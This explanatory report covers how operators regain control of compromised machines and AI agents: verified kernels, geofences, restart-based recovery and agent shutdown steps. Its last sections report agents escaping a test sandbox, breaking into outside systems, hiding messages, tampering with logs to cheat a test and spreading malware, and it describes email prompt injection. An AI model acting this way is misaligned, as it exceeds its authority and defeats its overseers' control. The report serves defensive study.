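The engineers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software and proved that a whole class of common memory errors could not occur. They also proved that the quadcopter would discard any message that was malformed or came from someone without the right credentials, and that any valid message that reached it would eventually affect the motors. Together these proofs come close to showing that the quadcopter was responsive, though they don't guarantee how soon it would respond, and a jammer could still stop messages from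 arriving. The red team spent another six weeks trying to break into the new version and failed.

In the next phase, the engineers added seL4, a microkernel, which is the small part of an operating system that needs full control of the computer. seL4 keeps programs separate and lets them communicate only as its settings allow. Its developers had proved that its code does exactly what its specification requires and that it enforces this separation. According to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*, Little Bird flew in July 2015 with seL4 on its mission computer, which handles communications and equipment such as cameras.

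This time the engineers gave the red team full control of one compartment, which ran ordinary Linux software for a camera. The red team destroyed the camera software while the quadcopter was flying but could not affect anything it needed for flight. DARPA's *HACMS* describes a repeat of the test on the Little Bird helicopter, in flight with two test pilots on board. The red team again failed to get out of its compartment, and the pilots noticed no difference in how the helicopter flew.

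The final demonstration produced the most useful result for AI controllers. The engineers had added a verified geofence, a monitor that overrides other software to keep the aircraft inside a set area, and used seL4 to protect the monitor from tampering. Neither malware loaded by a dishonest maintenance worker nor a camera with malware already inside could take Little Bird out of its area. An AI controller could run in the untrusted compartment in the same way, where it might still issue bad commands but could not rewrite the monitor that checks them.

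### What the proofs left out

Much of Little Bird remained unproved, as Cofer, Gacek and colleagues explain in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*. The helicopter's flight control computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system that had not been formally verified. They accepted this because the mission computer, which ran seL4, stood between the flight control computer and the outside world. Most of the tool that assembled the final software was not formally verified either.

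The engineers also assumed that attackers had no physical access, that the hardware worked correctly and that every command from an authorised user was legitimate, even one that would crash the aircraft. Cofer and colleagues say there is no straightforward defence if an attacker takes over an authorised user's identity. A geofence could still offer some protection if the stolen credentials don't also let the attacker change its boundaries.

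*UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) notes that the quadcopter's message checks protected only against malformed messages. It also describes an attack that threatens both the HACMS approach and runtime monitoring when either is used alone. The two methods protect against different things, so designers should combine them where they can.

A proof can also fail because an assumption was wrong. Fisher and colleagues describe tests that found 325 bugs in various compilers, the programs that turn source code into instructions for a processor. A few were in CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness, but these were in a part the proof didn't cover and in CompCert's description of the hardware. In about six years of computer time, the testers found no errors in CompCert's verified core of the kind they had found in every other compiler. This is a good record for formal proof, but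 it also shows the need to check what each proof covers and assumes.

Engineers cannot verify everything, mainly because proofs take too much work. The seL4 kernel has about 10,000 lines of code, and its proof took about 480,000 lines and 11 person-years. If the effort grew in proportion, a program of a million lines would take 1,100 person-years. An AI controller is even harder to verify because a proof requires an exact specification, and nobody can specify exactly what every pedestrian looks like. It makes more sense to verify the kernel and the guard, which are small, and leave the AI unverified.

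After the programme ended, DARPA brought the quadcopter to DEF CON, a large hacker conference, on 6 August 2021 and invited people to attack it, as Gernot (2021) announced on the seL4 developers' mailing list. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* reports that hackers had used a conventional quadcopter's camera to replace its encryption keys and fly it to their own base. The version with HACMS software withstood the attacks at the conference. DARPA has since applied the tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks, and DARPA (2025) said nobody had yet hacked the system.

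Most of this evidence comes from organisations that paid for the software or helped to write it. But the attackers had the source code, six weeks and a foothold inside the machine, which made their task much easier than that of most real intruders, and they still failed. DARPA's claim that the hackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in their compartment is too strong unless the assumptions are stated, because the guarantee would not hold on a processor that behaved differently from the one in the proof.

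### What government agencies advise for industrial plants

Few plants have a verified kernel, and the voluntary December 2025 guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC concentrates on simpler ways to limit AI. The agencies warn against letting language models make safety decisions because a model could invent plausible but false information and an operator could act on it.

The agencies also want plants to push data out to AI systems without giving those systems a standing connection back in. For example, a plant can copy its temperature readings through a one-way link to a separate server, where the AI reads them. An intruder who takes over the AI then has no direct route to the machinery. This works for an AI that only gives advice, since a person can carry its recommendations back to the plant. An AI controller has to send commands, so it must either run inside the plant's network or have the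 kind of inward connection the agencies want to avoid. Any such connection should accept only a few kinds of command, within fixed ranges.

The agencies advise limiting active control without a human in the loop, but they do not call for a ban. Where AI changes the control logic, they suggest setting points at which a person must step in, such as when a safety threshold or another sensor's reading requires it. They are concerned that human judgement is slow, and they also warn that AI may not meet the strict timing requirements of industrial equipment. The fastest protection on a grid may therefore be better left to conventional relays.

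The agencies recommend setting thresholds, such as a minimum level of AI performance, for returning to conventional automation or manual operation. This fallback resembles the Simplex architecture, with the plant's old controller as the backup. A plant that removes the old controller to save money when it installs the AI loses that backup.

### Slow reactions and too much trust

The braking formula shows how much waiting for a person can increase the stopping distance. An automatic guard with a half-second delay needs 50 metres, a driver who takes two seconds to react needs 80, and a remote operator who takes ten seconds to approve the braking needs 240. Only slow processes, such as the filling tank, leave enough time for approval that takes minutes.

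Even with enough time, people may not check alarms carefully. Suppose an AI controller issues 10,000 commands a day, one of which is harmful, and a detector catches 99% of harmful commands but also flags 1% of harmless ones. The operator gets about 100 false alarms for every real one, so an operator who dismissed every alarm would be right about 99% of the time. For this reason, CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real problems. If the detector flagged only one in 10,000 harmless commands, about half of the alarms would be real, and the operator would have much more reason to check them.

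An operator who has to approve every command starts approving out of habit after thousands of good ones. Thapa and colleagues list this automation bias among the ways people lose effective control of AI. Sharma and Pursiainen add that stress narrows people's attention and makes complicated situations harder to handle. They also argue that people are better than AI at interpreting events that nobody anticipated. A crisis may therefore require human judgement when people are least able to provide it, so Sharma and Pursiainen call for practice in simulations.

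Staff also need practice to run a plant manually, and may lose their skills when an AI runs it. To maintain those skills, the agencies recommend training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, including vibration, voltage and their own senses. The agencies give no figures for how quickly the skills fade. A plant could measure this by running on manual control for a few hours every month and recording how well staff cope.

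Human approval works better if people approve limits in advance and reserve individual approval for slow, important decisions. For example, an engineer might spend a day deciding that an AI may set a furnace anywhere between 180 and 200 degrees. An automatic guard can then check thousands of commands against that range, which would tire a person, and refer any request for 210 degrees to a person.

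### Bounded deployment and safety shields

In a 2026 proposal, Thapa and colleagues recommend "bounded deployment", which restricts an AI system's authority, its connections and how far the harm from a mistake can spread. The AI gets only the permissions it needs, reaches its tools through an intermediary, and requires human approval for certain actions. The operator also keeps a way to undo the AI's actions. This is broader than the agencies' advice on human approval, because most of the restrictions keep working when nobody is watching. In physical systems, however, resetting a valve won't repair a tank that has already burst, so irreversible actions need a guard that acts before they are carried out.

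*Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes an independent safety shield. When a learned model suggests a change, the shield checks whether it meets the plant's constraints and approval rules and whether staff could reverse it. If the suggestion fails, the shield substitutes a safe default, such as making no change. Ghanem points out that a shield can physically prevent unsafe actions, while training a model to avoid them does not.

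In Ghanem's simulation of a small factory with 74 devices, an attacker reached the industrial process in 24.7% of attempts against ordinary fixed defences. Simple automatic rules reduced this to 7.1%, and the learned model with its shield reduced it to 3.3%. But all the defences had to obey the same hard safety constraints, so the improvement is evidence that the learned model made better choices and provides little evidence of how much protection the shield adds.

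His shield also controls changes to security settings, such as stricter logins or closer monitoring, and does not check commands to machinery. Leaving a login rule unchanged is usually safe for a few minutes, but a car heading for a wall can't safely keep its controls as they are. A shield for physical commands therefore needs a working backup controller as well as a rule for rejecting bad suggestions.

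The table compares these proposals with the guidance and the HACMS geofence.

| Approach | What holds the AI back | What happens to a dangerous command | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance | Human approval and no standing access to the plant | A person rejects it, or the plant returns to conventional or manual control | The agencies' expert judgement |
| Bounded deployment | Narrow permissions, isolation and approval for certain actions | The restrictions block it, or staff undo it | A synthesis of earlier research |
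| Ghanem's safety shield | A separate check on each proposed security change | The shield substitutes a safe default | A simulation that does not isolate the shield's effect |
| HACMS geofence | A verified monitor that the kernel protects | The monitor overrides it | Attacks by professional hackers on real aircraft |

All four approaches depend on controlling who can change the limits. An intruder who can redraw a geofence or raise a furnace's maximum temperature does not have to defeat the guard, because the guard will enforce the new limit. Changing a limit should therefore require something that the AI and remote staff do not have, such as a key that someone turns at the machine. That person should also turn the key back afterwards, which did not happen at Petro Rabigh.

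## How can an operator regain control of a machine whose software is compromised?

A machine normally relies on its own operating system to carry out a shutdown or update command. An intruder who controls the operating system can discard the command, or report that an update succeeded while keeping their own program in place. Recovery therefore has to start from a root of trust, a small piece of hardware or fixed code that an intruder in the main software cannot alter.

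A technician can regain control of a single machine by unplugging it and reinstalling the software from a clean copy. This is too slow for a large fleet. If an intruder takes over 10,000 traffic-light controllers and each technician can repair ten a day, a team of 50 needs 20 days.

### From a reset to clean software

A root of trust can be small because it only has to start a chain of steps:

1. A reset stops everything the machine is running, and the processor starts again from the fixed code.
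2. The fixed code calculates a fingerprint of the main software, a short number that changes if anyone alters the software, and checks it against the version the operator approved. Engineers call this verified start-up.
3. If the check fails, the fixed code installs a clean copy from protected storage or from the operator's server.
4. Before it starts the main software, the fixed code locks its own storage with a latch, a hardware lock that opens again only at the next reset.

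Verified start-up can't detect an intruder who gets in later through a flaw in the approved software, so something has to force another restart. Many devices already have a watchdog timer, which restarts the device unless the software resets the timer regularly. This works well when software freezes, but an intruder can reset the timer as easily as the legitimate program can.

Other events can also trigger trusted code. *GAROTA* (2021) describes a root of trust for small processors that responds to a timer, a network message or a sensor input such as a button press. If the main software tries to interfere, the processor resets and runs the trusted code first. The design guarantees that the trusted code will run eventually, but that may be too late to prevent harm.

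### A watchdog that needs the operator's signature

CIDER, a recovery system for internet-connected devices, has a watchdog timer that resets the device, and only the operator's server can postpone the reset. *Dominance as a New Trusted Computing Primitive for the Internet of Things*, by Xu, Huber and colleagues, defines "dominance" as the server's ability to force a device to run any code the server chooses within a limited time. For traffic lights, the limit might be an hour, and the code might be a repaired program or a simple one that flashes red.

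The server creates signatures with a private key, and each device holds the matching public key, which can only check them. To postpone the next reset, the device's main software must get a signed extension from the server. Each extension contains a random number that the timer has just generated, so an intruder cannot reuse an old extension. If the server refuses to sign, the timer runs out and the device resets. The start-up code then contacts the server and installs the software the operator has chosen.

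Contacting the server at every start would be slow, so the main software can collect a signed "boot ticket" in advance, but compromised software with a ticket can survive one more reset. If the timer allows four hours each time, an intruder could keep control for about eight hours after the operator decides to remove them.

CIDER also depends on the operator to notice the intrusion. The fingerprint describes the software at start-up, so it does not change if an intruder later alters only the working memory. The server may therefore keep signing extensions until someone tells it to stop.

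Xu and colleagues built CIDER on three boards costing about $240, $35 and $15. The table gives the time before the main software starts.

| Situation | HummingBoard Edge ($240) | Raspberry Pi Compute Module 3 ($35) | Nucleo-L476RG ($15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without CIDER | 0.98 s | 1.25 s | 0.01 s |
| With a boot ticket | 1.25 s | 1.73 s | 4.35 s |
| Without a boot ticket | 6.42 s | 8.61 s | 17.50 s |
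| With an update to install | 15.60 s | 20.80 s | 30.20 s |

The update in these tests was 4 kilobytes, so a realistic update would take longer. Once the devices were running, CIDER slowed them by less than 1% on average, even when they fetched an extension every minute. The separate timer used a processor that costs less than $3 in volume, and Xu and colleagues estimate that a different design could cut the price to less than $1.

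These tests measured speed and compatibility. The argument that CIDER is secure is based on an analysis of its design, which includes about 23,000 lines of code on the device. The most exposed part is the networking code that fetches updates. CIDER keeps this code separate and treats it as untrusted, so an intruder who takes it over loses control at the next reset but might get in again until the internet provider blocks the attack.

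An attacker can cause resets by blocking the connection, as with other stops triggered by a missing signal. Xu and colleagues cite the security company Symantec's finding that fewer than 1% of network attacks of one common type lasted more than a day in late 2015. For longer outages, a device can start a protected "safe mode" program that keeps its network connection off. An elevator could then still carry passengers, but without remote diagnostics.

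### Restarting before the process reaches its limit

An eight-hour recovery is too slow for a tank that can overflow in ten minutes. Abdi, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Preserving Physical Safety Under Cyber Attacks*, schedule each restart according to how quickly an intruder could push the physical process out of its safe range.

After each restart, the device loads clean software from read-only storage and keeps its external connections off. A simple safety controller runs the process while another program calculates how long the device can safely reconnect. It assumes that an intruder will take over immediately and choose the worst possible commands. A restart time is acceptable if it meets three conditions:

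- The process stays within its limits until the restart is complete.
- The safety controller can then take over without letting the process cross a limit.
- The process reaches a condition from which the safety controller can keep it safe indefinitely.

The device sends the chosen time to a separate hardware timer, which can be set only once per cycle. The device then turns on its connections and hands control to the main controller. If no restart time meets the conditions, the safety controller keeps control and moves the process further from its limits.

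Suppose a tank has 20 cm of space left, and the fastest an intruder can raise the level is 2 cm a minute. The tank would overflow after 10 minutes. A restart takes one minute, during which the pump and valves keep following their last commands, so a restart that begins t minutes after the device reconnects has to satisfy

**2 × (t + 1) ≤ 20, which gives t ≤ 9 minutes**

If the inlet valve also takes a minute to close, the restart has to begin within 8 minutes. With that limit, the tank can still fill to the brim, so a careful operator might choose 5 minutes instead. The level can then rise by at most 2 × (5 + 1 + 1) = 14 cm, which leaves it 6 cm below the brim.

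The device can't wait another five minutes before its next restart, because an intruder who returns at once could fill the last 6 cm of the tank in three. The safety controller first has to lower the level. If it drains the tank by 1 cm a minute, recovering the 14 cm takes 14 minutes. Under constant attack, the device would be connected for only 5 of every 21 minutes, and the intruder would control it for all 5. The tank wouldn't overflow, but the plant would get little useful work from it.

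Abdi and colleagues tested the method on a two-motor laboratory model helicopter and a simulated warehouse with heating and cooling, using the same control board for both. They also tried a version without routine restarts. That version runs the safety calculations in TrustZone, a protected area inside the processor, and can switch to them in 12 millionths of a second.

| | Model helicopter | Simulated warehouse |
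|---|---|---|
| Longest time an intruder could have control without causing harm | 1.23 s | 6,235 s (about 1 hour 44 minutes) |
| Time to restart the board | 0.39 s | 0.39 s |
| Share of time available to the main controller, with restarts | 51.2% | 99.9% |
| Same share, with TrustZone | 85.1% | 99.9% |

Restarts barely disrupt the warehouse, because its temperature changes slowly, but they take up much of the helicopter's time. TrustZone more than tripled the range of conditions in which the helicopter's main controller could operate. Processors with a protected area like TrustZone generally cost more, so they make little sense for a warehouse.

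An earlier paper, *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (Abdi, Chen and colleagues, 2017), describes attacks on these systems. The attacks stopped the helicopter's main controller, falsified sensor readings inside the software and, in the worst case, turned off the motors as soon as the board reconnected. The helicopter never hit the surface below, but in the worst case it made no progress along its route, much like the tank under constant attack. In the warehouse, the attacker turned on both heaters with the outside temperature at 45°C, but the board restarted before the room went above its 30°C limit.

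The guarantee depends on accurate sensors and an accurate model of the process. Restarting removes a program that falsifies readings, but it can't correct a GPS signal that is false when it reaches the receiver. If a tank's inlet pump is larger than the model assumes, the tank could overflow before the restart.

### What a restart cannot fix

A clean copy of the software still contains the flaw that let the intruder in, so the intruder may return within seconds. Only a patched version removes the flaw, and writing the patch can take weeks. Until then, the machine may have to run without its network connection.

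Frequent restarts can still help against an intruder who needs time. Suppose the chance of damage is 1% in the first hour after a restart and then grows quickly. With a restart every hour, the chance of damage over a day is 1 − 0.99²⁴, or about 21%, and without restarts it could be much higher. But restarts can also increase the risk. If an attack has a 5% chance of working just after start-up and never works later, starting the machine 24 times instead of once raises the risk from 5% to 71%. Abdi and colleagues likewise found in their 2017 paper that restarts at fixed intervals do not improve security for every system.

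Varying the software makes a repeat attack harder. Abdi and colleagues changed the order in which their programs started and ran, so an attack that relied on one arrangement might fail the next time. *YOLO*, another proposal, combines varied software with resets every few seconds and relies on the machine's inertia to keep it safe between resets.

An intruder may also alter the stored software so that the attack survives a reboot. Hounsinou, Banerjee and colleagues (2021), in *Work-in-Progress*, say that existing restart methods could not prevent this, and propose verified start-up as the remedy. Abdi and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming read-only storage, which an operator can update only by visiting the machine. This protects the clean copy from remote tampering but also prevents remote repairs, while verified start-up lets anyone with the right key change the copy.

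CIDER assumes that the server is secure, but a thief could steal its signing key. That key authorises both extensions and new software, including a replacement for the public key stored on each device. The thief could install their own public key, and the devices would then reject the real operator's commands until technicians visited every one. Using separate keys for extensions and updates would reduce the damage. The extension key has to stay on a connected server, but the operator could keep the update key offline and require two people to use it. A thief with only the extension key could keep a compromised device running but couldn't install anything on it.

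Older equipment often lacks the necessary hardware. Even on the Raspberry Pi board, Xu and colleagues had to add a $2.09 security chip and solder on a wire so that a reset would reach the storage. An engineer can do that in a laboratory, but probably not to thousands of controllers that have been in service for ten years. Some implanted devices cannot take a new program at all. *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices* describes a 2018 security update for Abbott's implanted defibrillators, which correct dangerous heart rhythms. Devices that couldn't accept the update could have their radio communication turned off instead.

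Some processes also can't pause while their controller restarts. They need a second controller that runs different software.

### Updating a pacemaker inside a patient

In August 2017, Abbott recalled about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States to correct security flaws. The pacemakers stayed in the patients, as the purpose of the recall was to install new firmware, the software built into a device (Mezher, 2017, *Abbott Recalls 465,000 Pacemakers for Cybersecurity Patch*).

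CISA's *Abbott Laboratories' Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017) describes how a nearby attacker could bypass a pacemaker's authentication and change its settings. The attacker could also drain the battery by sending repeated "wake-up" signals. Researchers had demonstrated such attacks publicly, but they required considerable skill.

The pacemaker update took about three minutes and required a visit to a clinic, according to the American Hospital Association (2017). The association knew of no patient harmed through the flaws. At three minutes each, the updates alone would take more than 23,000 hours for all 465,000 pacemakers. Requiring a visit slowed the repair but also prevented an intruder from sending false firmware to thousands of patients over the internet.

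The update itself carried a small risk. According to CISA, a pacemaker could lose its settings, return to its old firmware, switch to back-up mode or stop working completely. For patients who depend on their pacemaker, CISA advised doctors to consider doing the update where they could provide temporary pacing or replace the device. Nobody recommended removing working pacemakers as a precaution.

Doctors therefore had to compare two small and uncertain risks. As an illustration, if one update in 100,000 ended in complete failure, updating every pacemaker would cause four or five failures. An update can thus be worthwhile for the whole group and still need extra care for some patients. *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* cites a study in which 25% of patients received the update at their next clinic visit and no pacing failures occurred. This is reassuring about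 the procedure, but it also suggests that most of the patients still had the flaw after that visit.

### What "clean" means for an AI controller

An AI controller can run an unaltered program and still be compromised, because much of its behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The operator needs trusted copies of three things:

- The weights determine how the model responds to its inputs.
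- The configuration tells the system which model to load, how to interpret its sensors and which limits to obey. A false setting that makes 100 degrees look like 80 could make a sound model overheat a furnace.
- The training data lets the operator rebuild the model if nobody can trust the weights.

Verified start-up can check the weights and configuration the same way it checks a program, if the designers include them. CIDER's basic check covers only the first program file, though other software can extend the check. A controller that checked only that file might then load weights that an intruder had replaced.

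A matching fingerprint proves only that a file is the approved one. If someone corrupted the training data before the operator approved the model, the corrupted model will still match. The operator therefore also needs to test the model's behaviour, for example by giving it recorded plant conditions on a separate computer and comparing its commands with known safe ones.

Random tests of a restored model easily miss rare faults. A model that gives a dangerous command in one situation out of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 random tests. It takes about 30,000 tests to have a 95% chance of finding the fault. If an intruder has trained the model to misbehave only when it receives a particular pattern of readings, random tests may never include that pattern. A restored model that passes its tests therefore still needs a guard that blocks dangerous commands.

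CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to define a known good state for AI systems in industrial plants so that staff can tell when to restore from a backup. They also recommend recording the AI's inputs and outputs, and these records could help staff find when a model that learns from plant data began to behave differently, and so which backup to use. The agencies also recommend continually refining models with new data, but the owner then has to trust each new version. To keep a known good state while refining a model, an owner can train new versions away from the plant so that the running controller never changes by itself. The owner can then test each version in simulation and keep every approved version with the data used to train it.

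Some owners won't have a model file to check, because the supplier runs the model on its own servers. The agencies suggest asking suppliers where they host their models and whether the product can work without a constant internet connection. An owner who relies on the supplier's copy can disconnect from it but has to wait for the supplier to restore it, so the plant needs another way to run in the meantime.

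### Running the plant by hand

For a process slow enough for people to control, the last fallback is staff who know how to run the equipment manually. In Minnesota, manual operation gave the towns time to repair their controllers. It requires suitable equipment and enough trained staff.

A "manual" button on a touch screen may still send its command through the compromised controller. A hand switch wired directly to a pump motor bypasses the controller, as does a valve with a wheel turned by hand. Staff also need gauges they can read at the machine, since the control-room screens may show false values.

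Manual operation also takes more people. Plymouth had compromised controllers at 16 sites. If one worker could look after four sites by hand, the town would need four workers on each shift, or twelve to cover a day. A utility that had cut staff because of automation might be unable to find that many workers.

A plant can lose its manual skills through staff turnover alone. Suppose a tenth of its operators leave each year and their replacements never learn to run it by hand. After ten years, only about 35% of the operators will have ever done it, and they may not have practised for a decade. Written procedures help, and CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend them for all operations, but they can miss things operators know from experience, such as how a pump sounds when it is running dry.

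The agencies say that keeping people involved in the AI's decisions also keeps them trained. That is probably true for judging whether a command makes sense, but it is less convincing for physical tasks, because someone who approves a valve setting on a screen doesn't learn where the valve is or how hard it is to turn. Staff need to practise those tasks on the real equipment, at a quiet time when the automatic controls can take over again if something goes wrong.

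Operators should also practice returning to automatic control. Staff at the Polish heating plant began doing so while the intruder was still in the network. If manual operation gives staff enough time, they can first copy the logs, remove the intruder's access and check the clean copy of the software, then reconnect one machine at a time.

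## How is a compromised software agent stopped?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and software tools carry them out, with little step-by-step direction from a person. An agent on a laptop might read the owner's email, edit files and run code. Of the six systems compared earlier, a laptop is the easiest to switch off, but an agent's work can continue on other computers after the laptop is off.

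The language model usually runs on the supplier's servers. A program on the laptop sends it text and carries out the actions it returns. Ending that program, or process, stops the exchange on one machine, but five things can outlast it:

- Credentials: the agent's passwords, keys and tokens still work for anyone who has a copy.
- Scheduled jobs: a server may start a task hours later, whether or not the agent is still running.
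- Copies: the agent may have started more of itself on other machines.
- Other agents: agents that received its messages or keys can carry on with its work.
- Changes: altered files, new accounts and published software stay as the agent left them.

Suppose a misbehaving agent on a laptop saves a key on a cloud server at 4 p.m. and schedules a job there for 2 a.m. Staff shut the agent down at 5 p.m., but at 2 a.m. the job starts a new copy, which logs in with the saved key and doesn't need the laptop.

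### What happened after OpenAI's first clean-up

The best-documented case of stopping agents is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated test environment during internal cyber security tests and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that only OpenAI staff could use. No outsider was directing the agents, so they were not compromised in the sense used here. But they were acting outside their operator's authority, and stopping them took the same steps as stopping an agent that an intruder controls.

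OpenAI had tried to clean up once before the attack. According to its technical report, responders found on 5 July that agents had gained administrator control of an internal software service. The responders took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had reached the internet again through a different flaw.

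The agents also found a new way to exchange messages. Their model had been in training while earlier agents used the service as a message board. The clean-up removed the old message board but could not remove anything the model had learned from using it.

The agents behind the Hugging Face attack also left key material in storage. On 19 July, agents running a different model found it and used it to regain administrator access. The earlier agents did not have to be running for this to happen.

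### Six steps, in order

Stopping a compromised agent completely requires dealing with everything that can remain after its process ends. The table lists the steps in order, with what OpenAI did at each one from 20 July.

| Step | What it deals with | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Halt execution | Running agents and their copies | Stopped the active tests and ended six programs that agents had started |
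| 2. Revoke credentials | Accounts, keys and tokens | Removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created |
| 3. Cut network access | Outside connections and messages between agents | Blocked outgoing connections and disabled 311 storage areas used for messages |
| 4. Cancel queued work | Jobs waiting to start | Blocked the test from running at all |
| 5. Preserve logs | Evidence of what happened | Kept files from an outside account the agents had used |
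| 6. Undo changes | Altered files, settings and machines | Reinstalled compromised machines and began rebuilding the systems around them |

The first three steps should follow each other within minutes, because an agent that is still running can use a valid credential to create another credential. Cutting the network also limits the use of credentials that nobody has found yet. If several agents share keys, staff need to halt them all at the same time. Pausing a cloud machine is usually better than deleting it, since deletion also erases its memory.

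Logs come fifth in the list, but staff must not destroy them during the first four steps. The Polish heating plant lost its logs when staff reset the controllers. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that some of OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs as part of an effort to cheat on their test. An agent should therefore be unable to edit or delete the logs of its own actions.

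Preserved files helped connect the investigations at OpenAI, which operated the agents, and Hugging Face, the victim. Responders at OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in the files and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation. Hugging Face had begun revoking access before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved.

Reading the logs can be difficult. Thomas Wolf, a founder of Hugging Face, said that safety restrictions prevented closed language models from analysing the attack on the company, according to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*. Hugging Face switched to an open model that it could adapt and run itself. An organisation that plans to use AI to analyse attacks should check beforehand that its model will do so.

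Changes can be impossible to undo once they have spread. In a separate incident, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in PyPI, a public library of code. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* reports that the package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. PyPI removed it, but that did not clean those systems. One of them, a security scanner, exposed credentials that the agent used to get into a security company's infrastructure.

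An agent with administrator rights may have made changes that nobody knows about, so rebuilding the machine from a clean copy is safer than reversing changes one by one. Neither method can retrieve stolen information, such as the four private code repositories that OpenAI's agents downloaded from Hugging Face.

OpenAI was still shutting down models nine days after it began. It reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work using that family of research models. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model involved and of models derived from it. It later identified another, little-used version from the same family and shut that down on 29 July. A complete list of running models, kept up to date before the incident, would probably have shortened the shutdown.

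### A 15-minute token and a 90-day key

A token is a temporary pass that a login service gives to a program, while a key may work for months. If an intruder copies both from an agent, ending the agent's process does not disable them. Unless staff also revoke them, the intruder can keep using each until it expires, which might be 15 minutes for a newly issued token and 90 days for a newly issued key.

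Intruders will usually copy a credential partway through its life. If they are equally likely to copy it at any moment, the token will work for another seven and a half minutes on average, and the key for another 45 days. The table also gives the chance that each still works 9 or 54 days after the copying. OpenAI took that long to discover what its agents had done in the two incidents described below.

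| | 15-minute token | 90-day key |
|---|---|---|
| Longest use after the process ends | 15 minutes | 90 days |
| Average use after the process ends | 7.5 minutes | 45 days |
| Chance that it still works after 9 days | 0 | 90% |
| Chance that it still works after 54 days | 0 | 40% |

Staff can revoke a key before it expires, but only if they know that it exists and which services accept it. Revoking a token may not stop it immediately, because many services accept any token with a valid signature without checking with the login service whether it has been cancelled. Those services will accept the token until it expires, and a lifetime of 15 minutes is short enough for most office systems.

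An intruder who steals both a 15-minute token and the longer-lasting credential that the agent uses to get new tokens can keep renewing their access. Even with only the token, an intruder could use the 15 minutes to create a new administrator account, which would still work after the token expired. Staff therefore need to check what an intruder did with a stolen token, even if it expired weeks ago.

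Short tokens work much like the "keep running" signal described earlier. An operator who stops issuing them ends the agent's access within 15 minutes, even if nobody can find or reach the machine it runs on. The drawbacks are also similar. Each agent has to renew its token 96 times a day, and if the login service fails, every agent soon loses access.

### Instructions hidden in an email

An intruder can take advantage of an agent through prompt injection without stealing a credential. Suppose an employee's agent can read email, open company files and send messages. An outsider sends an email containing instructions to collect recent contracts and forward them. The model receives both the employee's request and the email as text, and may follow both. If it does, the agent opens the contracts with the employee's permissions.

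Every login in this attack is genuine, so a stronger password would not help. The log shows the employee's agent opening files that it is allowed to open. Revoking the agent's credentials stops the theft, but restoring them can start it again because the email is still in the inbox. Staff also have to remove the injected text from the inbox, shared documents and any notes the agent keeps between sessions.

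Coding agents are exposed in a similar way, because they read instructions and settings from project files. SC Media's summary of a review by the OWASP GenAI Security Project describes two waves of self-spreading malware in May and June 2026 that exploited coding assistants' configuration files to keep running. The first wave compromised more than 170 software packages. A developer who deletes an infected package but leaves an altered configuration file in place may have to repeat the cleanup.

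The success rate of injection depends on the model and the task. The high rate against GPT-4o in the robot tests described earlier is cause for concern, but it cannot be used as an estimate for office agents, which take different inputs and may run newer models that resist injection better.

A low success rate per email gives limited protection, because an attacker can easily send many emails. If each malicious email independently had a 1% chance of working, at least one of 200 would work about 87% of the time. At 0.1%, the chance would still be 18%. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that rejects one message will probably reject a near copy, but an attacker can vary the wording.

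It is therefore safer to assume that some injected instructions will get through and to limit what the agent can do. For example, an agent that reads email from strangers could be allowed to draft replies but need a person's approval to send files outside the company. OWASP's review also concludes that prompt instructions alone cannot reliably contain an agent.

### How long the 2026 incidents went unnoticed

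In both of OpenAI's best-known incidents of 2026, the unauthorised access ended long before the company discovered it. The second involved the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an Australian government portal. On 18 June, an agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending was refused some data it requested, and then got into non-public files on the portal.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
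|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI discovers its agents' role | 20 July | 11 August |
| Days from first access to discovery | 9 | 54 |
| OpenAI tells the system's owner | 20 July | 10 September |
| Days from discovery to notice | 0 | 30 |

A fast stop command on 20 July could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended a week earlier. Detection had already used up all the time available for a response.

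OpenAI had earlier chances to respond. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack began, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to a test and found that the agents were using an internal service as a message board, but the staff on call advised them that they did not need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or did not act on, and OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Stopping the test might not have prevented the attack, which used a different flaw, but it would have given staff a reason to look at the message board sooner.

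OpenAI's technical report is the main source for these early warnings. The company had asked the outside investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Even for that week, the records had gaps, and there were so many logs that the investigators used other AI agents to help read them, as Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) reports. So their estimate that about 700 agents took part is approximate.

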